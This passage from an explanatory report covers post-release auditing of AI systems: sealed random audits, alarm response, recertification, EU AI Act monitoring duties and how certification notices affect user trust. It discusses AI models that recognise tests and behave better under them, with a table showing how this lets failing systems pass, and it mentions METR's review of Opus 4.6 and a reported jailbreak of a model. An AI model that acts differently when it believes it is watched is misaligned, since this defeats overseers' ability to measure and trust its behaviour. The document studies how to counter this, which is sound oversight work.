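METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests, and knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident.

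Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to counter awareness that never appears in written reasoning. This access would let them repeat suppression experiments like Anthropic's. An auditor of the refund assistant is unlikely to get it, because neither the auditor nor the shop has the weights.

Auditors can also make tests more realistic. One technique takes a real conversation, removes the model's last answer, and has a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine messages still left clear traces of the model that wrote the original conversation. The technique is useful before release, when a new version has no customers. After release, auditors can do better by judging what the system actually did for customers.

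### How a sealed audit works

A sealed audit is a review of real cases that an auditor chooses at random in advance and keeps secret until the system has acted. The system can't recognise the audited cases because they are ordinary customer requests. deVadoss gives a formal design. For the refund shop, with 10,000 requests a day, a 30-day audit could run as follows:

1. **Commit.** The auditor randomly picks 628 numbers between 1 and 300,000, adds a long random string, and publishes the digest of both.
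2. **Let the system act.** The assistant handles all 300,000 requests as usual, and the shop records every one in the same way.
3. **Judge.** Independent reviewers compare the outcomes of the 628 chosen requests with the refund policy.
4. **Reveal.** The auditor publishes the numbers and the random string. Anyone can recompute the digest and confirm that the auditor did not change the list after seeing the outcomes.

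The random string keeps the list secret. Without it, if the auditor had picked only one request and published the digest of its number, anyone could have computed the digests of all 300,000 numbers and found the match.

The shop could still cheat at the third step, because the reviewers' request for records reveals which cases matter. It should therefore publish a digest of each day's complete records before the reviewers request any, so that they can detect later changes.

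### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let *N* be the number of requests and *n* the number audited. Let *Yᵢ* be 1 if request *i* ends in an unauthorised refund and 0 otherwise. Each request has the same chance, *n*/*N*, of being in the sample. The assistant has no information about the list, so its decision on a request cannot depend on whether the auditor chose it. The expected number of failures in the sample is therefore

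Σ *Yᵢ* × (*n* / *N*) = *n* × (Σ *Yᵢ* / *N*).

Dividing by *n* gives Σ *Yᵢ* / *N*, the true failure rate over all requests. For example, if 2,400 of the 300,000 requests end in an unauthorised refund, the true rate is 0.8%, and the auditor can expect about five failures among the 628. A sample may contain more or fewer, so the auditor still needs the exact upper bound that the certified claim uses.

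If the assistant treats some ordinary requests as tests and handles them more carefully, the calculation doesn't change, because that extra care is as common across customers' requests as it is in the auditor's sample. The sample also reflects the actual mix of uses, even if the shop declared a different one.

In an ordinary test, the tester creates cases that are separate from real requests. Let *p* be the failure rate in real use, *d* the chance that the system recognises a test case, and ε the share of failures it avoids when it recognises one. The test then measures *p*(1 − *d*ε) instead of *p*. This formula assumes that the system never mistakes a real request for a test.

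deVadoss calculated what this does to a certificate. In the example, an auditor examines 400 cases, the failure limit is 5%, and a system passes with at most 11 failures. A system that recognises a test case avoids 60% of its usual failures. The table shows how often a system that breaks the limit would pass.

| True failure rate | Ordinary test, recognises none | Recognises half | Recognises three quarters | Recognises all | Sealed audit |
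|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 74.3% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

With a true rate of 6% and full recognition, only 2.4% of test cases fail, so the system usually passes. More test cases would not help, since they would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

These calculations did not involve running a language model, and the 60% is an assumption. If recognition prevented only 10% of failures, a system with a true rate of 6% that recognised every test would pass just 0.8% of the time. The value of a sealed audit therefore depends on how much recognition changes behaviour, which is still unsettled, but an auditor can use one without settling this first.

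Auditors can also use the same sample to judge the evaluator who certified the system. If the evaluator predicted a failure rate *r* and the true rate is *p*, the average squared error over the audited cases is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Scoring the evaluator on tests the system can recognise would reward a prediction that matched the system's good behaviour in those tests.

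### What a sealed audit needs

The auditor needs access to real cases, including the conversation, the order record and the payment. The outcome must also be clear enough to judge afterwards. Staff can compare a refund with a written policy, but they may never learn whether medical advice harmed the person who followed it.

Privacy is the main obstacle to such access. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers' search for the 2025 faults, and outside reviewers would face at least the same restrictions. The refund audit would expose about one conversation in 480. The shop could remove names and addresses, let reviewers read the cases only on its own computers, and publish just the totals. Removing too much would make the review useless, though, because a reviewer can't judge a refund without the purchase date. Customers should also know that somebody may read their messages.

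The person who judges the cases must be independent of the shop. If the shop's managers decide which refunds count as unauthorised, they can lower the measured failure rate even if the auditor drew the sample carefully. deVadoss treats this as an institutional problem that statistics cannot solve. Reviewing 628 cases at five minutes each takes about 52 hours, so an independent review would be affordable for a shop of this size.

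The choice of cases has to stay secret until the assistant has acted. If the shop turned on extra logging only for the chosen requests, or sent them to a special server, the assistant might detect the difference. Recording every case the same way prevents this. The shop could also turn its 50 daily reviews into a sealed audit by having an outsider choose the cases, publish a commitment to the list each morning, and reveal the list after the reviews.

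Even a sealed audit that meets all these conditions has practical limits. It finds harm only after customers have suffered it, so it can't replace testing before release. It also can't replace the shop's own attack tests. deVadoss leaves open what happens when a system's behaviour changes the mix of requests it receives, for example when word spreads that the assistant is generous and more people send disputed requests. As a next study, deVadoss proposes trying the method on a real software agent, deliberately leaking which cases are in the audit, and measuring how much the results change.

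*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves that no finite assessment can by itself bound failures after observation ends. This includes sealed audits, so the refund shop needs a new sealed sample for every period that its signal covers.

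## Responding to an alarm and renewing certification

Suppose the sequential test on the refund assistant's live requests raises an alarm after reviewers find 12 unauthorised refunds in 500 cases. The shop must now find out whether the alarm is real and what caused it, while customers keep sending 10,000 requests a day.

### Confirming the alarm

Even a monitor that raises false alarms in at most 5% of certificate periods without a breach can produce many false alarms relative to real ones, because breaches are rare. If one period in ten has a breach and the monitor catches 90% of breaches, 100 periods would produce an average of 9 real alarms and up to 4.5 false ones, so up to a third of alarms could be false.

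The 2.4% failure rate in the 500 cases that set off the alarm probably overstates the true rate, because the test stopped when failures had bunched together. Reviewers therefore need fresh cases, drawn at random from requests that arrived after the alarm. They should also draw some unreviewed requests from before it, in case the failures came from a burst of fraud that has already ended.

In a fresh sample of 628 requests, it again takes 12 failures to show that the rate is above 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of seeing that many is only 60%, and otherwise the most likely result is "unknown". Sampling about 1,200 requests raises the chance to almost 90%. At five minutes per request, ten reviewers can check them in under two days.

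At a 2% failure rate and €80 a refund, the shop loses €16,000 a day, or €32,000 over two days. It can limit the damage before it knows whether the alarm is real, for instance by temporarily lowering the maximum refund the payment software will release. If the harm is severe or irreversible, such as when a customer's private file has already leaked, the default rules in *R-BED* have the operator stop the system before investigating.

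### Finding the cause

A breach can come from a fault in the measurement, a change in use, a change in the system, or a new attack, and each leaves different traces.

| Possible cause | What the shop checks | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement fault | Old cases with known verdicts, judged again | Reviewers or the AI judge now give different verdicts |
| Changed use | Share and failure rate of each kind of request | The shares have moved but the rate within each kind has not |
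| Changed policy | Dates of policy updates | The failures involve a rule that changed recently |
| Changed system | Digest, probe set, provider's notices | The same probes get different answers |
| New attack | Conversations and accounts behind the failures | A few accounts or one trick explain most failures, and the fixed attack set gives its old score |

Checking the measurement first makes sense because it takes little effort and a fault there makes the other comparisons unreliable. None of these checks is conclusive, though. Even with full access, Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to trace the bug in their coding assistant.

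Two causes can also occur together. When the auditor certified the assistant, it failed on 0.1% of routine returns, which made up 90% of requests, and on 2.5% of disputed requests, which made up the other 10%. Suppose the failure rates are now 0.5% and 5%, and disputed requests have grown to 40% of the total. The overall failure rate has risen from 0.34% to 2.3%. The new mix alone would have raised it to 1.06%, and the new failure rates alone to 0.95%. Averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders, as with the attack sets, attributes about 1.0 percentage point of the increase to the mix and 0.9 to the assistant. The shop would have to deal with both, because undoing either change alone would leave the rate at about 1%.

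*R-BED* divides the repair into six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. An operator may record a stage as complete only after meeting that stage's conditions. When the possible harm is serious, the repair must be verified by people who did not make it. The last stage requires at least one change to the evaluation, such as a new test scenario. Otherwise, an operator might repair the system but keep the test that missed the fault.

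### Continue, restrict, roll back or withdraw

If the fresh cases show no breach, the assistant can continue, but the shop has to start a new sequential test, which has its own risk of a false alarm. If the certificate limits the total risk of a false alarm to 5% over its whole life, the shop must have reserved part of that 5% for the new test.

A restriction works only if it blocks the way the harm occurs. Sending the assistant 500 requests a day instead of 10,000 limits the total loss, but a fraudster whose request is among the 500 still gets paid. For serious harm, *R-BED* therefore does not accept a smaller share of traffic as enough. The operator must also name a control outside the model that stops the harm, and have evidence that the control works. For the shop, this could be a rule in the payment software that holds every refund on a disputed request until an employee approves it.

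Rolling back means restoring an earlier configuration. It is a natural choice after a bad update, and the shop can use the digest to confirm that it has restored the right files. Rolling back does little against a new attack, and the provider of a rented model may have retired the old version.

When an AI system is withdrawn, its work passes to the fallback, which may be less ready than the certificate suggests. If a shop receives 10,000 refund requests a day and each takes an employee five minutes, the work takes 833 hours, or a full day for 104 people. Few shops that automated their refunds will have kept that many staff. A shop with 20 refund staff could handle about 1,900 requests a day, so its backlog would grow by about 8,000 requests a day. A drill would reveal the staff shortage before a real alarm.

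### The cost of withdrawal

Suppose the assistant's failure rate really has risen to 2%, or 200 wrong refunds a day, and staff make mistakes on 0.5% of requests. Replacing the assistant with staff would reduce wrong refunds to 50 a day. The withdrawal is a success if only wrong refunds are counted.

Preventing the 150 wrong refunds saves the shop €12,000 a day. But if five minutes of an employee's time costs €2 more than the assistant's work, using staff costs an extra €20,000 a day. The shop is then €8,000 a day worse off, before counting customers who give up waiting.

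*Conformance as a Distribution* gives the general rule. Let the assistant fail at rate *p*₁ and the fallback at a lower rate *p*_f, and let *f* be the fallback's extra cost per request, measured in units of one failure. Withdrawal reduces the total loss only if

*f* < *p*₁ − *p*_f.

Here *f* is 2/80 = 0.025, while *p*₁ − *p*_f is 0.015. Full withdrawal would save money only if the assistant's failure rate exceeded 3%. A measure that counts only failures leaves out *f*, so withdrawal looks better by that measure whatever it costs.

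In a simulation of 2,000 streams of tasks, deVadoss raised a system's failure rate from 2% to 20% halfway through. A monitor detected the change after 55 tasks on average and switched to a fallback that failed 1% of the time. This reduced the average number of failures from 220 to 41. Total losses also fell when each task handled by the fallback counted as a loss equal to 0.15 failures. They rose when it counted as 0.20, though there were still 41 failures. deVadoss concludes that incident reports should include how much work the fallback did and the losses from using it. Otherwise a regulator can't tell whether a fall in incidents is an improvement.

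The shop can do better than using only the assistant or only staff by dividing requests between them. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.5% of routine returns and 15.5% of disputed requests, which make up a tenth of the total. Sending only the disputed requests to staff prevents the same 150 wrong refunds a day as sending them every request, for €2,000 instead of €20,000. This would pay for itself even if disputed requests took three times as long.

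This kind of calculation has limits, because an operator that wants to stay in business has a reason to exaggerate the cost of its fallback, and some harms have no sensible price. *R-BED* records harm to privacy or dignity separately from financial loss, and does not let business benefits outweigh a prohibition. A high fallback cost also doesn't entitle the shop to keep its certificate. The shop may decide to keep using an assistant that fails 2% of the time, but it can no longer claim a failure rate below 1%.

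### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The alarm had come from outside the company, when Amazon researchers demonstrated a jailbreak of one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Both models returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

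The cause was a new attack, so restoring an earlier configuration of the same model would not have been an obvious remedy. Anthropic added a filter instead. F5 reported a success rate of over 99% for the filter, but how much protection this gives depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A certificate would need to state how many attempts the tests allowed, and someone other than the developer would need to repeat the tests.

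The filter changed the configuration of every product built on Fable 5. If the refund assistant had used the model, the shop would have had to check whether the filter, which also flagged some legitimate requests, now blocked valid refunds. For example, it might have blocked a customer who was returning a lock and described how the lock had failed to keep a burglar out. The shop might still have been able to use its old evidence about wrong payments, but not its old evidence about refused customers.

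A count of successful attacks would make the withdrawal look perfect, because nobody can attack an unavailable model. But customers had to find a substitute for 19 days. A shop that had already certified its assistant with a second model could have switched to it on the first day. The others had to choose between using an untested replacement and having staff do the work. Lawfare's analysis describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice, although the government's executive order of the same month disclaims any licensing requirement. The decision to withdraw a model may therefore come from somebody who has not agreed to the thresholds in the operator's certificate.

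### Evidence with an expiry date

After a repair, the shop has to decide which tests to repeat. Repeating all of them after every change is safe but expensive, and would discourage small improvements. *R-BED*, which Vishal Kumar Srivastava published in November 2026, proposes that a change should affect only the evidence that depends on the changed part.

Each piece of evidence has a record of the configuration tested, the date, the uncertainty, a review date and, where needed, a hard expiry date. The record also lists the parts the evidence depends on, such as the model, the prompt or the payment tool, and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. The table gives the default consequences of a change.

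| Dependency on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Void |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can't support new decisions until somebody repeats the test, but it can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes void, the claim that rested on it returns to "unresolved", and the person who authorised the system must reconsider the authorisation.

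Srivastava applies this to an invented refund agent with four pieces of evidence. A small edit to the prompt affects none of them. A major model change voids the test of refunds over the limit, requires a retest of the control that keeps customers' data separate, and requires a review of a monitoring drill. It does not affect a drill that measured how fast staff notice a failure.

The result depends heavily on how the operator rates the dependencies. In the example, a server outside the model blocks refunds over the limit, and testers checked it by forcing such payments directly. One could argue that this evidence hardly depends on the model, so a new model should not void it. Srivastava chose the ratings to reproduce a table in an earlier specification, so the example shows that the rules can be applied consistently but not that the ratings are right.

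Authorisations expire too, and none may outlast the evidence it depends on. If the shop's refund audit is valid for 90 days and its attack test for 30, the shop must repeat the attack test to authorise the assistant beyond 30 days. This rule is sensible because a recent audit of ordinary requests could otherwise conceal an outdated attack test.

The scheme has gaps that matter for a rented model. It responds only to declared changes, so if the provider changes the model without saying so, every record remains formally valid. The shop could close this gap by treating an alarm from its probe set as a major change to the model until it learns more. The operator also decides what counts as a patch, and has a reason to call most changes patches. The rules do not add up small changes, and Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on the total.

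*R-BED* is a proposal, and Srivastava says that none of its components has been empirically validated. The paper lists seven hypotheses that others could test, including that teams can maintain the records at an acceptable cost. So far, the public software includes only a demonstration script for the register of evidence.

### Taking the test again

Once it has repaired the assistant, the shop applies for a new certificate. Each audit gives a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% up to a 5% chance of passing. After ten fresh audits, the chance of at least one false pass is

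1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A shop that makes ineffective repairs and keeps applying therefore has a good chance of eventually getting a certificate. deVadoss compares three ways to handle this.

With fixed resets, every audit uses the 5% level, regardless of earlier results. This rule is simple and treats a repaired system as new. It limits the risk in each audit but not across the whole series.

Halving allows a 2.5% risk in the first audit, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous risk in each later audit. These risks add up to less than 5%, which limits the chance of ever certifying a bad system, however many audits follow. But an audit of the same size soon becomes impossible to pass. With 628 cases and a limit of 1%, the shop may have one failure in the first audit and none in the next three. It would fail the fifth even if all 628 decisions were correct. Even with an excellent assistant,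 the shop would have to pay for ever larger audits because of mistakes in versions it replaced long ago.

Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, treats the permitted error like money in an account. Suppose the account starts with 0.0475 and the shop takes its first audit at a 2% level. If the assistant fails, the account loses 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020, and 0.027 remains. If it passes, the account gains 0.05. A firm that keeps failing is limited to stricter and stricter audits, while one that passes can continue indefinitely. The method guarantees that the expected number of false certificates, divided by the expected number of all certificates plus 0.95, is at most 5%. For a firm with many certificates, no more than about one in 20 is false on average. The guarantee does not limit the chance of issuing at least one false certificate.

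deVadoss simulated 5,000 series of 24 audits each. In each audit, the system was good with a probability of 70%, and otherwise had a failure rate exactly at the limit.

| Method | What it guarantees | Series with at least one false pass | Good systems certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed resets | At most a 5% risk in each audit | 23% | 94% |
| Halving | At most a 5% risk over all audits | 1% | 21% |
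| Alpha-investing | A limited share of false certificates | 34% | 92% |

Because most of the systems in this simulation were good, fixed resets did better than alpha-investing in both respects, and a smaller share of their certificates was false. If every system were exactly at the limit, fixed resets would keep issuing false certificates at a steady rate, while under alpha-investing the failures would soon use up the account. The guarantee of alpha-investing therefore protects a regulator that doesn't know how good the applicants are.

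A firm could abuse that account. After certifying ten simple systems, it might have 0.5475 saved up, which would let it test a doubtful system at a level of 35%. A certifier using the method would need to cap the level of each audit. It would also need to keep one account per firm, because a firm could otherwise register the same assistant as several products and open a new account for each.

For a single high-stakes product, dividing the 5% equally among a planned number of audits seems the better compromise. With ten planned audits, each gets 0.5% and needs 528 cases without a failure, compared with 299 at the 5% level. Under halving, the tenth audit would need 988. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass an audit of 528 cases 59% of the time, but one of 988 cases only 37%. Once the shop has used its ten audits, the certifier could ask for evidence that the system is fundamentally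 different before granting more.

### What EU law requires after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*).

The refund assistant would probably not fall under this duty. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat customer-service agents as high-risk only when they are part of decisions about credit or insurance. The shop would have to reconsider whether the duty applies if it let the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments.

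Sources differ on when Article 72 starts to apply, because an amendment changed the timetable in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* states that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* dates the monitoring duty for certain regulated products to 2 August 2026, but its *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* refers to a grace period.

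The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III of the AI Act, which define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so it formally applies from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

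That date seems to have little practical effect. Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems on the market when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider with an older system thus has a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

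The amendment also removed the European Commission's duty under the original Article 72 to set binding details for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with an optional template by 2 September 2027. Each provider still needs a plan, but providers of similar systems may measure different things, which will make their results harder to compare. Older copies of the Act, including activeMind.legal's, still contain the binding version.

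### Gradual drift and "substantial modification"

A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition works for a new model or a new use, but it fits gradual drift badly because there may be no single change to assess.

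Suppose a series of small updates each raises the refund assistant's failure rate by 0.05 percentage points. After 14 updates, the rate has risen from 0.34% to 1.04%, which is above the assistant's limit. The shop would need almost 230,000 test questions per version to detect one such step with 80% power, so it could truthfully report no significant change after every update. This is another reason to compare each version with the certified threshold as well as with the previous version.

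In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a new assessment. Ferrario proposes to settle such disputes by comparing the system's function, its full list of requirements and how well it meets them. By that standard, the hospital now has a different system unless the provider had planned the changes in advance.

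Nannini and colleagues distinguish adaptation that the provider expected and tested from learning or emergent behaviour that it did not. An agent that chooses between documented tools is still covered by its assessment, but one that accumulates memories across conversations and gradually begins to use its tools in new ways may not be, even if nobody has changed a file. They call this difficulty the "deepest structural tension" in the current framework and trace it to the EU's general product rules, whose test for modified software was written for separate updates.

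They advise saving regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and permissions, and setting a level of drift that triggers a review. They also argued in April 2026 that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace could not lawfully go on the EU market at the time. The amendment has since moved the relevant requirements to 2027 and 2028, so the argument now applies to those dates.

deVadoss would add legal force to the expiry date. If a regulation required a certificate with an expiry date and a withdrawal rule, an operator that ignored either would be breaking a duty it had put on record. An injured customer would not have to prove that a careful operator would have acted differently. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which an aircraft's airworthiness certificate stays effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

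### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some updates to medical AI before they happen. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the agency's predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies what changes it expects to make and how it will make and test them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer must also monitor performance in real use.

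The EU Act's exemption for planned changes to systems that keep learning is similar to the FDA's plan but narrower. The main difference is that the second part of the FDA's plan commits the manufacturer to a method of testing, in addition to the list of changes.

A voluntary plan for the refund assistant could work the same way. It might let the shop correct spelling in the prompt after running the probe set, update the returns policy after 299 test cases without a failure, and move to a minor new version of the model after a full audit and attack test. A change that failed its test would not go live. Any change not on the list, such as allowing the assistant to offer compensation, would need a new certificate.

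Such a plan avoids both the cost of recertifying after every edit and arguments about whether a change was substantial. It also means that much of the judgement happens at the start, when the operator knows least about how people will use the system. If the certifier accepts a broad list of changes with weak tests, the operator can replace most of the system without another outside check. Limiting the total change from the system as originally certified would reduce that risk.

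## Reporting the result to users

The refund shop now has an audit result, an attack test and a plan for alarms, but its customers, bank and insurer have seen none of these. They usually get only a short notice that the assistant is "still as certified".

### What the notice supports

The words support only the conclusion that fewer than 1% of refund requests probably ended in an unauthorised refund during the audited period. That conclusion covers one configuration and the kinds of request that the certificate lists, but readers can easily infer more.

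Suppose customers start asking the assistant whether a faulty heater is safe to use until the courier collects it. No auditor has checked such answers, so the notice gives no reason to trust them. It also gives little assurance against unknown attacks, because testers tried only certain methods, for a limited time, before a certain date. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls a clean result against its attacks "not a certificate of safety".

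The notice also doesn't show whether a particular decision is correct. Suppose the assistant refuses 600 of its 10,000 daily requests, and 140 of those refusals are wrong. It wrongly refuses only 1.4% of all requests, but 23% of its refusals are wrong. A customer who has just been refused should therefore ask an employee to check, even if the notice is accurate.

The certified limit covers money the shop should not have paid, which matters mostly to the shop and its insurer. Customers care more about how often the assistant refuses valid refunds, so a notice addressed to them should give that rate as well.

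### A bad notice and a good one

A bad notice might appear beside a green tick:

> Our AI refund assistant is independently certified as safe and 99.7% accurate.

The number is based on two unauthorised refunds in 628 requests. But "accurate" suggests that it covers every kind of error, and the count left out wrong refusals. The number also describes only the sample, and the true rate of unauthorised refunds could be three times as high. Nobody can test the claim without a date or a version, and "safe" could refer to fraud, data protection or something else.

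A good notice takes more space:

| Refund assistant | Still as certified on 5 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 100 refund requests end in a payment that our policy does not allow. |
| Evidence | An outside auditor checked 628 requests, drawn at random from 1 to 30 June, and found 2 such payments. If the true rate were 1% or more, a result this good would have at most a 5% chance. |
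| Valid refunds refused | 9 of the same 628 requests. The true rate could be as high as 2.5%. |
| Configuration | Version 31. We rent the model, and its provider could change it without telling us. Our test on 4 July ruled out a rise in wrong decisions of more than 1 percentage point. |
| Attacks | Three experts spent 40 hours each attacking the assistant, finished on 20 June, and found no reusable trick. |
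| Gaps | Requests in Polish, of which the auditor saw only six; tricks discovered after 20 June; questions about anything except refunds; the decision on your own request, which an employee will check if you ask. |
| Expiry | 20 July, or earlier if we change the assistant. After that, treat the result as unknown. |

The attack test is valid for 30 days, so the whole notice expires on 20 July, although the audit result would last longer.

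Few customers who want a refund will read the full version. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, reports a concern that technical metrics would overwhelm or bore end users. The shop's chat window could link to the full version and show a short one: "This assistant was still behaving as certified on 5 July. This does not guarantee the decision on your request. An employee will check it if you ask." The short version has to include the date and the warning because many customers will read nothing else.

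The full notice avoids the phrase "95% confidence" because people interpret it in different ways. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings for single answers. Some took the rating as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but a customer who sees "95% confidence" on a notice could make the same mistakes.

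### "No change", "no data" and "passing"

"No change found" can describe a strong result or a weak one. Suppose the shop asks an old and a new version 500 different questions each, and each version gets ten wrong. The test found no change, but the failure rate could still have risen by about 1.5 percentage points. With 5,000 questions and 100 failures per version, the test could rule out a rise of more than about half a percentage point. The notice should therefore state how large a change the test ruled out.

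Missing data can look even more like success. If the two employees who review live cases are on holiday for two weeks, the sequential test receives no new cases and cannot raise an alarm. A dashboard that shows the latest result stays green, even though nobody samples any of the 140,000 requests the assistant handles in that time.

| What happened | Misleading wording | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
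| A small test found no significant difference | No change | No change found; a rise of up to 1.5 points is possible |
| A large test found no significant difference | No change | A rise of more than half a point is ruled out |
| Nobody has reviewed a case since 30 June | Passing | No data since 30 June; status unknown |
| Reviewers found 5 failures in 628 cases | Passing | Not enough evidence to confirm or reject the claim |

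The shop can handle missing data by publishing the date of the next update. If the update doesn't arrive by then, the display should switch to "unknown" automatically.

### Whether labels improve people's judgement

A label is useful if it leads people to rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. Most experiments instead measure whether people trust a labelled system more, which is easier to test.

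The results on that question conflict. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than plain ones. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less, which could hurt a small firm that has a good system but can't afford an audit. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, and intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

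*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people how an AI adviser had been checked had almost no effect. In the study, 520 participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much an adviser should invest for them. Each was randomly assigned a human adviser or one of three versions of an AI adviser. The first version came with no information about its quality, the second with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation known for car inspections, and the third with a mathematical proof that it respected clients' preferences.

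| Average result | AI, no information | AI, certified | AI, formally verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Money invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance, but people felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one presented without information. This could be a risk for a resilience signal, because someone who has read that a system passed its tests may feel able to predict what it will do.

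Trust in the issuer may explain part of the conflict. An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The concern that the label is meant to address may also matter. A resilience signal is mostly about performance, and *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about performance are harder to address.

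Experience seems to outweigh the certificate. Tausch and colleagues told some participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year and others that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a large effect. In *Certified But Imperfect* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2026), a study of 644 people, certification raised trust and lowered vigilance by about 5% before people used the system, and the effect faded with use. An unreliable system also disappointed people more if it was certified. Customers may therefore be most at risk in the first days after they see a notice, because they are less watchful and have no experience of the assistant yet.

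None of this shows whether the added trust is justified. Warren and colleagues came closer to testing that in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant saw one correct or incorrect chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One incorrect answer gave the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was correct.

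A high-confidence label raised the average accuracy rating by 0.15 points compared with a low-confidence label. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by about the same amount, and the label had about the same effect on both. If the effects add up, a label that was always right would double the gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers, to about 0.3 points, and one that was always wrong would close it. These effects are small, and the differences between kinds of indicator vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Still, the results suggest that people follow a label whether or not it is accurate.

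Links to evidence can mislead in the same way. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and found that reference links increased trust even when they were broken or invented. A link from the refund notice to the audit report could therefore increase customers' trust even if the report did not support the claim, so someone other than the customers has to check whether it does.

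Warning users about a system's behaviour does not necessarily stop that behaviour from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it. It did not measurably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

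Even here, "no change found" needs careful interpretation. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. For their strongest warning, the 95% confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 0.09 in people's willingness to repair the conflict. But the interval for people's belief that they were right included reductions of up to 0.20, so the warning may have helped a little.

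All these experiments used fixed labels or indicators. Tests of a resilience signal should use a notice that can expire or switch to "unknown". Researchers could give some participants a reliable assistant and others an unreliable one, vary the notice, and count how often people ask an employee to check a decision. A useful notice would increase these requests mainly among people with the unreliable assistant. Until such results exist, the shop should not count on customers to protect themselves by reading a notice.

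### Who should run the signal

Participants in the NIST workshops asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings, and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. Each party that could take on these roles lacks something that another has.

| Who runs it | Access | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving software and updates, but few of the shop's records | None | Wants to keep customers |
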